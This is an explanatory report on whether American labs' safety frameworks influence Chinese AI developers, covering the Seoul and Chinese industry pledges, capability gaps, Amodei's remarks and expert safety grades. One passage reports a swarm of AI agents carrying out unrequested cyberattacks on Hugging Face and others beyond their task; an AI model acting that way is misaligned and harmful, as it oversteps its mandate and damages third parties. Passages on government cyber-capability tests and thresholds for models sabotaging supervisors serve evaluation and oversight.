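# Whether American AI Labs' "Race to the Top" on Safety Reaches Chinese Competitors

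## What is the "race to the top", and which Chinese companies would it have to reach?

The "race to the top" is the idea that when one AI company visibly invests in safety, its competitors come under pressure to match or exceed it. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, popularised the phrase. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, which is sceptical of the idea, describes a plan in which a developer shows that it can stay among the leaders while putting safety first, safety becomes something companies compete on, and the others have to follow. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, a company drops a precaution because its rivals do without it.

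Safety frameworks are the usual example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out how it would assess and reduce potentially catastrophic risks from its models. Soon afterwards, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, its chief executive called for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on each other's ideas for such policies. OpenAI then produced a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 many companies promised to write something similar. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* criticizes how Anthropic presented the RSP but credits it as a likely catalyst for these later frameworks and commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies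 that have adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy coming first doesn't prove that it led to the others, because governments were also asking for such policies and some of the 11 companies might have written one anyway.

The same policy also shows how the race could reverse. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote it and gave up a central commitment, as The Star reported in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026). GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

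### Four practices that could spread

A safety framework is a policy that a company writes before it knows what its next model can do. Its core is usually a set of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will apply certain safeguards before going further. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to separate policies. It also provides for Risk Reports, which Anthropic aims to submit to independent outside reviewers.

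Developers publish a model card, or system card, with a particular model. Thin cards contain only benchmark scores and terms of use, while fuller ones also describe what happened when testers tried to get dangerous help from the model or looked for signs that it would deceive its users. Many companies publish cards without having a framework.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Interpretability is needed because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, so developers can't simply read them afterwards. In the 2023 remarks, Amodei said Anthropic would probably require "a detailed and precise understanding of what is going on inside the model" for models at a high risk tier.

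Safety staff are employees who test models, design safeguards, and study how models go wrong. Employing them is the hardest of the four practices to observe from outside. Frameworks and cards are public documents that anyone can count and compare, and interpretability research is usually published in papers, but a company can employ many safety researchers or almost none without saying so.

Safety terms in Chinese sources can also be hard to interpret. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), who visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, explain in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and that in China it has more often meant public safety and social stability than loss of control over AI systems. They saw signs that this was beginning to change. Still, a Chinese company's "safety team" may work mostly on politically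 sensitive content, and a "safety assessment" may have nothing to do with biological weapons.

### The Chinese developers

The seven companies that matter most here differ in ownership and in whether they release open weights, meaning they post a model's trained weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Leading American companies generally keep the weights of their best models private. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay stresses that open weight differs from open source, because the developer of an open-weight model may disclose nothing about the training data or how it made the model.

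- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund. It is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, and intends to keep releasing open weights. It became famous with its R1 model in January 2025; its main models in 2026 were V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash.
- Alibaba, the publicly traded e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. It has released many of them with open weights but keeps some of the strongest, such as 2025's Qwen3-Max, behind its own paid interface.
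- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. It makes the GLM models and released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026.
- Moonshot AI is a privately held Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. It was preparing a Hong Kong listing in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. It tends to launch a model on its own service and schedule the open weights for a week or two later, as it did with Kimi K3 in July.
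- MiniMax, based in Shanghai, also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) ranked its M3 model level with DeepSeek V4 Pro among open-weight models that June.
- ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok and Douyin, makes Doubao. It keeps its main Doubao models closed and has released some smaller models with open weights.
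- Tencent, the Hong Kong-listed owner of WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models, now labelled Hy. It has released open weights for several of them.

The list could also include Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that Baidu pursued a closed strategy before releasing the weights of some of its flagship models. Xiaomi now has widely used models. But the field is shrinking. Graylin and colleagues noted that the Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on show in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

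Money and limited access to chips partly explain why so many of these companies give their weights away. American export controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers can buy. If a company publishes its weights, other firms can run the model on their own machines, so it can reach more users than the developer could serve itself. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. But at about the same time, Chinese authorities were reportedly considering restrictions on overseas access to the most capable models, so the openness may not last. Open weights matter for safety because anyone who downloads a model can remove its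 safeguards.

### Bodies that are not companies

Much of the Chinese AI safety work that foreign readers encounter comes from outside these seven firms. The largest source is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institute. It trains its own models, including the open-weight InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a widely used system for testing other developers' models. Its AI45 programme includes work on interpretability and trustworthy AI. Paul Triolo, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating advanced models. But he found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

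Concordia AI is a smaller, Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, tests models and reports on Chinese safety policy. It does not sell a competing frontier model. In 2025 it and Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. The framework is much like the policies of American companies, but it does not bind any commercial developer.

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international evaluation standards, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance studies catastrophic risks. Their work is evidence of what Chinese researchers and officials think. But the race to the top is a claim about companies that compete for customers, so a paper from a state-backed institute is evidence for it only if a company changes its behavior in response.

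### How close Chinese models stood in late 2026

On 27 October 2026 the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general ability. Some of the scores are below. The lower ones come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

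| Model | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |

The best Chinese model in the table, Kimi, is 12 points behind the leader, and the next two Chinese models score below Anthropic's small, cheap model. Artificial Analysis was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, so a closed Chinese model could in principle score higher than Kimi.

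Other figures from 2026 make the gap look very small. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, and linked the latest narrowing to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Three weeks later, that model family scored little more than half of Claude Opus 5.5's total. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7 percent in the spring.

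Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis also found a gap of only 3 points on the previous version of its index. For version 5, it moved 60 percent of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, and the gap grew to 12. The wider gap deserves more trust because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so leaked questions may not explain the whole change. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models trailed by more on private tests (roughly 8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

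Estimates of the gap in months are easier to picture, though most are older. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. A later CAISI (2026) assessment found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

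Kimi K3 followed in July. Nathan Lambert, who writes on open models, guessed in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the gap had shrunk to about three to five months. Government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability were less favorable. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

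These results suggest that the best Chinese models were roughly half a year behind in late 2026, perhaps a little less on familiar tests and more on hard practical work. That is close enough for their developers' safety practices to matter. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, which the testers took as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gave it access.

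The gap may widen in 2027. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and on American chips in overseas data centres, and both are becoming harder to use. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing smaller model. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if a US rule that took effect on 19 November cuts off its overseas computing entirely.

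## How is one company's safety work supposed to move a rival, and does Anthropic say it works on China?

Outsiders have to be able to see an American company's safety practice before it can change what a Chinese company does. People the Chinese company depends on, such as customers, job candidates, fellow researchers or lawmakers, then have to start expecting the same of it. Finally, the Chinese company has to decide that matching the practice will hurt it less than disappointing them.

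Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest account of this process in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which describes three routes. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes other companies to match those practices. And when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better.

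Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the employers they turned down what it was. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in adopting it too. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei names no practice or company here, so outsiders can't check the story, but he does specify who puts pressure on whom.

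He also thinks the race to the top works better when the responsible company leads. He admits this creates a problem, because a safety-minded company that stays in front also speeds up the whole field.

### Which pressures reach a Chinese company?

Distance hardly limits who can see a company's safety work. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) observes that political analysts in Beijing read the same Twitter feeds, blogs and papers as American technology-policy specialists, though with much more distrust.

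Some safety decisions are hard for any outsider to see. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it didn't want to start a race. A delay that outsiders don't know about puts no pressure on anyone, and other companies started the race anyway.

Customers are a weaker source of pressure. Some can choose between American and Chinese models. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance has pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. A bank in Singapore could in principle refuse to use Kimi until Moonshot published the kind of safety tests that Anthropic publishes. But buyers seem to care mostly about other things. Amodei said in early 2025 that a model's strength accounted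 for 80 to 90 percent of how much it mattered as a competitor. Anthropic expects that if Chinese developers win foreign customers, they will do so with low prices and models that customers can run on their own machines. Buyers inside China can apply even less pressure, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there and they can't credibly threaten to switch to it.

Recruits could put the pressure on Chinese companies, because Chinese and American companies hire from overlapping groups of researchers. An engineer might turn down DeepSeek for Anthropic and say that safety was the reason. In the best-documented recent case, however, the researcher preferred DeepSeek. Liu Shengyu wrote in a blog post on 13 September 2026 that he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed because he wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. He especially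 didn't want Anthropic to control it. Zhang reports that the post went viral, that several prominent Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically, and that the online comments overwhelmingly supported him.

One employee and a crowd of commenters may not represent Chinese engineers in general. But Liu is doing roughly what Amodei asks of Anthropic's recruits by saying publicly which practice won him over, in his case openness. If many Chinese engineers think as Liu does, competition for staff will push Chinese companies toward releasing their weights rather than toward stronger safeguards.

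Peer pressure depends on whether the rival respects the company setting the example. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) drew responses from both the United States and China. Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, and he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside testers with access much like an employee's. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both responded favorably. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for the industry, advocated similar steps.

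China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's rhetoric hostile and groundless in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

The comparison is imperfect because the essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China, and Chinese readers were probably reacting mainly to that. Altman and Musk also gave up nothing by approving. But Chinese readers saw the safety proposal and the chip proposal in the same essay, by the same man. Zhang concludes that Chinese technologists, who have the closest contact with American AI researchers, are starting to see anti-Chinese ideology as the Americans' only motive. An engineer in Hangzhou who wanted to adopt one of Anthropic's practices might then do better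 not to mention its source.

### What Amodei said when an interviewer asked about China

That leaves lawmakers, and Amodei has explained why he doesn't expect them to connect the two countries. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, interviewed him shortly after DeepSeek released R1 and Amodei published an essay in favor of strict export controls. Lawfare published the conversation on 5 February 2025 as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Schneider asked him how the logic of a race to the top with China compares to that of one with Western companies.

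Amodei answered that Western companies can coordinate because one law can bind them all. If legislators require a safety practice, Anthropic has to follow it and knows that OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI do too. He added that companies follow a voluntary example in large part because of the mere threat of a law. When one company behaves far more responsibly than its rivals, regulators have a reason to go after the rivals, so those companies have a reason to improve first.

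"But I don't think that's possible between the US and China," he went on. He called the relationship a "Hobbesian international anarchy", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who described life without government. No authority stands above both countries, so nobody can point to Anthropic's safety practices and threaten to require the same of DeepSeek by law.

This is a large concession, because the threat of legislation was the only means of enforcement that Amodei offered in reply to the question, and he said it stops at the border. His November 2026 account relies more on pressure from recruits, customers and the media. Those pressures could in principle cross a border, but each looks weak between an American and a Chinese company. Amodei's point about law has a partial exception, because the European Union's AI Act applies to both Chinese and American companies that offer their models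 in Europe.

He was fairly sceptical about cooperation between the American and Chinese governments but thought they should try. He understood, though he stressed that this was second-hand, that American officials who had raised AI safety with China had met little interest. He could imagine treaties or shared goals making things perhaps 10 percent safer, which he thought well worth having. He compared such commitments to companies' safety frameworks, which no law then required and which companies followed to different degrees.

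Amodei thought two rival powers might agree to hold back if someone could show convincingly that AI systems were about to threaten civilization. He said the existing arguments worried him but came nowhere near that standard, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their first task.

He also hoped that Chinese developers would copy Anthropic's methods, such as interpretability, constitutional AI (training a model to follow a written set of principles) and techniques for supervising AI systems as they become more capable. "We can only hope that these ideas diffuse everywhere, including to China," he said, adding that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy them.

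Near the end, Schneider asked Amodei whether he had a message for DeepSeek. Amodei said Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's model would give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find elsewhere. He said it did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested and had no blocks at all. He didn't think models were dangerous in this way yet, but he thought they might be later that year or the next. His first hope was that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States. Failing that, he wanted them to take the risks seriously, noting that most American AI companies had said these risks could be real. Publicly telling a rival that it has failed a safety test is a form of peer pressure, but Amodei had no consequence to impose if DeepSeek ignored it.

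He said much the same in March 2025, when his host at the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether China cared about responsible scaling. He replied that laws could create some restraint among companies in the United States and allied democracies. He supported talks with China but was "not especially optimistic" about them. At most, he expected narrow measures, comparable to those for nuclear safety, against AI systems that act on their own against human interests.

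The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has the same structure. Anthropic acts alone at first, hoping that other companies will match it and governments will require them to. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards. Democratic governments also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the order isn't strict, but he relies on example to move American companies and on diplomacy to move China.

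### What Anthropic credits its policy with

A year after the ChinaTalk interview, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped an earlier promise to pause, and reviewed how well its own example had worked. Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the original policy to work in four ways. The policy would force Anthropic to build safeguards in time. It would encourage other developers to write similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws. It would help create agreement about the risks. And governments would be ready to help by the time models needed safeguards that no single company could provide.

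Anthropic judged that the race to the top had succeeded. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", and that some companies had added filters like its own against biological-weapons content. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Amodei had made a stronger claim at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that the other companies "all followed suit", though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic's peers had "come around to the same positions" it had been advocating.

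The February assessment names no Chinese company. That is weak evidence that the RSP had not influenced one, since Anthropic was explaining a policy and named only two of the companies that had written something similar. It also had little reason to praise Chinese developers, whom it soon criticized for weak safety practices. But Anthropic was making the best case it could for the RSP, and citing a Chinese company that had followed its example would have strengthened that case.

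Even for American labs, the claim rests mostly on timing. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, but Google DeepMind didn't publish its own until May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, so "within a few months" fits OpenAI much better.

Anthropic's account of what went wrong bears more directly on China. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the test results would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but the results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to resolve this was also inconclusive. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

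Amodei said in 2025 that only compelling evidence would get the United States and China to restrain themselves together. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its thresholds had not produced a case strong enough to persuade even its own industry.

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks, including on the AI company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. Amodei gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down. In November he welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He doesn't say that the attacks led to the hotline. If they did, an accident at one American company did more to bring the two countries together on safety than another company's good example.

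### Would a larger American lead bring more influence?

Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper on competition with China, describes another way to affect AI safety there. It calls for the United States to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic writes that responsibly building such a lead "augments our ability to influence AI safety in China and elsewhere". It also supports talks with Chinese experts, which it believes have the best prospects when the American advantage is large.

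Part of the argument is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. If American and Chinese developers are equally advanced, both will feel pressure to release models quickly and skip careful testing, and governments will be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei gave ChinaTalk the example of a country that is two years ahead, which can spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. This is a good argument about American models, but it gives Chinese companies no reason to become more careful, because a company that is behind still has every reason to hurry.

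The other part is about bargaining. In the paper's favorable scenario, the United States gains leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance. Amodei had likewise told ChinaTalk that he wanted democracies to negotiate international rules "from a place of strength". That might work, but it isn't a race to the top, because governments make concessions to gain or avoid something, whether or not any American company has set a good example.

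One version of the argument relies on rivals following the leader's example. Amodei believes a company raises its rivals' standards more when it is ahead, and Chinese developers do study whoever is ahead. But a Chinese company that admires Claude's coding ability may copy that and ignore Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic gives no past case in which a wider lead made a Chinese developer more careful.

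Critics doubt that Beijing would accept the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't agree to slow down if the agreement keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that limits both sides. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that raised the possibility that Chinese leaders would move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became lasting. Xiang, in the Global Times article, finds it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

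Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, since chip controls weaken companies that compete with it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence. There is hardly any so far. The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind, so nobody has yet seen how Chinese developers would behave with a gap of 12 to 24 months. If the new American limits on overseas computing widen the gap in 2027, some evidence may emerge.

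### Methods can spread without any pressure

The strongest case that an American example can reach China is that published techniques are free to copy, which doesn't depend on customers, recruits or laws. An engineer can use a technique while disliking the company that invented it. Many safety techniques also make a model more useful. Constitutional AI reduces how much human feedback a developer has to collect. Amodei said in 2025 that interpretability was just beginning to show commercial value, after having none in the first four years that Anthropic worked on it.

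An example can also save rivals from having to find out for themselves whether something works. Anthropic reports that it put its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse into practice "at reasonable costs". These include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Before anyone had done this, a developer could reasonably say that such filters would cost too much or spoil the product. That is now harder to say, for Chinese developers as much as for American ones.

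Chinese companies are well able to use the safety methods that American labs publish for free. Anthropic describes their talent as world-class, and it accuses some of them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Developers who study their competitors that closely are unlikely to overlook those methods.

However, copying works best for techniques that benefit the company adopting them. A promise to hold back a profitable model doesn't make the model any better, so a company needs some outside reason to make that promise. Open weights also make copying harder, because a developer can run classifiers on every request only when people use the model through its own service.

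If American practice reaches China mainly through free copying, Chinese companies should have adopted interpretability and training methods sooner and more fully than safety frameworks or delayed releases. That would count as American influence, but not as a race to the top in Amodei's sense, because nobody would have pressured the companies to do it.

### Four tests of influence

If a Chinese company publishes a safety framework a year after Anthropic does, it may have learned from Anthropic. It may also be keeping a promise to a foreign government, obeying a Chinese regulator or reassuring investors before a stock listing. Four tests help tell these explanations apart.

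- Timing. The Chinese practice has to come after the American one, and a short gap is more suggestive than a long one. This test can rule influence out, but it can't establish it. Companies whose models reach the same dangerous abilities at about the same time may respond in similar ways without looking at each other.

- Borrowed text or method. Two frameworks that both mention biological weapons have little in common. It means more if a Chinese company uses the same unusual threshold, runs the same test or cites an American paper. Even then the borrowing may be indirect, for instance through the Seoul commitments or a Chinese research institute.

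- The company's stated reason. A developer may say that it acted because of what an American company did. Such a statement is useful, but companies choose their reasons to suit the audience. Given the hostility toward Anthropic that Zhang describes, a Chinese company might well keep quiet about an American source, so its silence doesn't count for much.

- The lack of a better explanation. This is the hardest test, because it asks whether the company would have done the same thing if the American company had done nothing. Regulation, international commitments, customers' demands and a shortage of chips can all produce behavior that looks like imitation. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't clearly pass, since the approaching Seoul summit might have been reason enough to publish one, and a Chinese company's framework should have to meet the same standard.

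## Has any Chinese company adopted a safety framework like Anthropic's?

As of early December 2026, no Chinese company seems to have published its own equivalent of Anthropic's safety framework. However, most of the leading Chinese developers have signed joint pledges that resemble parts of an American framework, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has written a full framework that any developer could use.

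### What Z.ai promised in Seoul

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the first Chinese developer to promise a safety framework. On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced that Zhipu and 15 other companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

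The Seoul commitments also set out what a framework should contain. Under the framework, a company assesses its models for severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It says which safeguards will keep its models below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep a model below the thresholds, the company doesn't develop or deploy it. The UK government noted in its press release that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this condition too.

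The organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, joined later.

None of the three appears to have kept the promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts 20 companies that have agreed to the Seoul commitments and 12 that have published frameworks. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories with no framework: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR didn't count as full frameworks.

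Twelve of the 17 signatories from outside China published a framework, and none of the three Chinese signatories did. Three companies are too few to prove much, and Mistral, a Western company, also ignored the promise. Still, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the UAE and Cohere in Canada all published frameworks, so the practice has spread well beyond the United States.

### What Chinese companies signed at home

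In December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, released its own pledge, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Seventeen companies signed it, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, but not Moonshot.

The Chinese pledge covers much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments:

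| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Have expert testers attack the model before each release or update |
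| Danger thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the thresholds | No equivalent |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company carries it out | Disclose safety measures, and describe a model's abilities, limits and risks |
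| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part governments, researchers and the public play in assessing risks | Accept general oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| Security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source releases | No specific clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Study risks to society and help with the world's greatest challenges | Study the risks of new applications and help with society's most pressing challenges |

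Singer compared the two texts and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones, because the promises were similar and the language was sometimes identical. The resemblance is clearest in the clauses on testing by simulated attack, responsible staff, and telling the public what a model can and can't do.

The Chinese drafters left out the thresholds and the promise to stop. The nearest equivalent to a threshold is the "risk baseline", but a company can set its baseline at any level, keep it private and carry on when a model exceeds it. The signatories also didn't promise to publish a framework, so a company could honour every clause without producing anything like Anthropic's policy.

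Chinese signatories and Anthropic commit to testing for different things. The Chinese signatories prioritize a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Those tests show whether a hospital or a bank can rely on the model. Anthropic's thresholds cover risks such as a model helping someone produce chemical or biological weapons, or sabotaging the people supervising it. A very reliable medical model might do badly on the biological-weapons test because it knows so much biology.

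The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul commitments on open-source releases, at least on paper. The Seoul commitments cover protecting unreleased weights but have no specific clause on what a company should do before releasing weights publicly, which is how most of the Chinese signatories distribute their models. The Chinese text has such a clause, but it doesn't say which measures would be appropriate.

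Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy and was trying to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. The companies had their own reason to prefer softer language. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a serious promise to stop would have to apply before release. Such a promise would be hardest on the companies that depend on releasing weights to find users.

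### The 2025 renewal and DeepSeek's disputed absence

A new version of the alliance's pledge came out in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was released under the auspices of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed network of institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five commitments stayed the same, the sixth now included assessing how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations, and a new seventh covered international cooperation.

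The drafters still defined no thresholds and did not specify which frontier risks they meant. They also removed the 2024 wording in which signatories promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Whether DeepSeek backed the new version is unclear. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) calls the company "conspicuously absent" from the second round. But Concordia AI reported that the pledge's website showed five companies, including ZTE and the phone maker Honor, joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. A reader commenting under the article by Elmgren and colleagues called it misleading, saying that the second round was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

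Most likely, DeepSeek never withdrew its 2024 signature and didn't publicly endorse the 2025 additions. The dispute is less important because the additions wouldn't have committed DeepSeek to a threshold or a framework either. Companies have also disclosed little about carrying out the pledge. The website summarised 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found fairly generic and uninformative about what any one company does.

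In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of alliance-led commitments, this time on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This was again a joint pledge, so it doesn't make up for the lack of companies' own policies.

### How outside experts graded the companies

The best recent check on individual companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine developers. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Z.ai, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta replied, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

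The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute also gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain to make the comparison fairer.

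| Company | Country | Published its own framework | Grade for framework | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | United States | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | Yes | D | F |
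| DeepSeek | China | No | F | F |
| Mistral | France | No | F | F |

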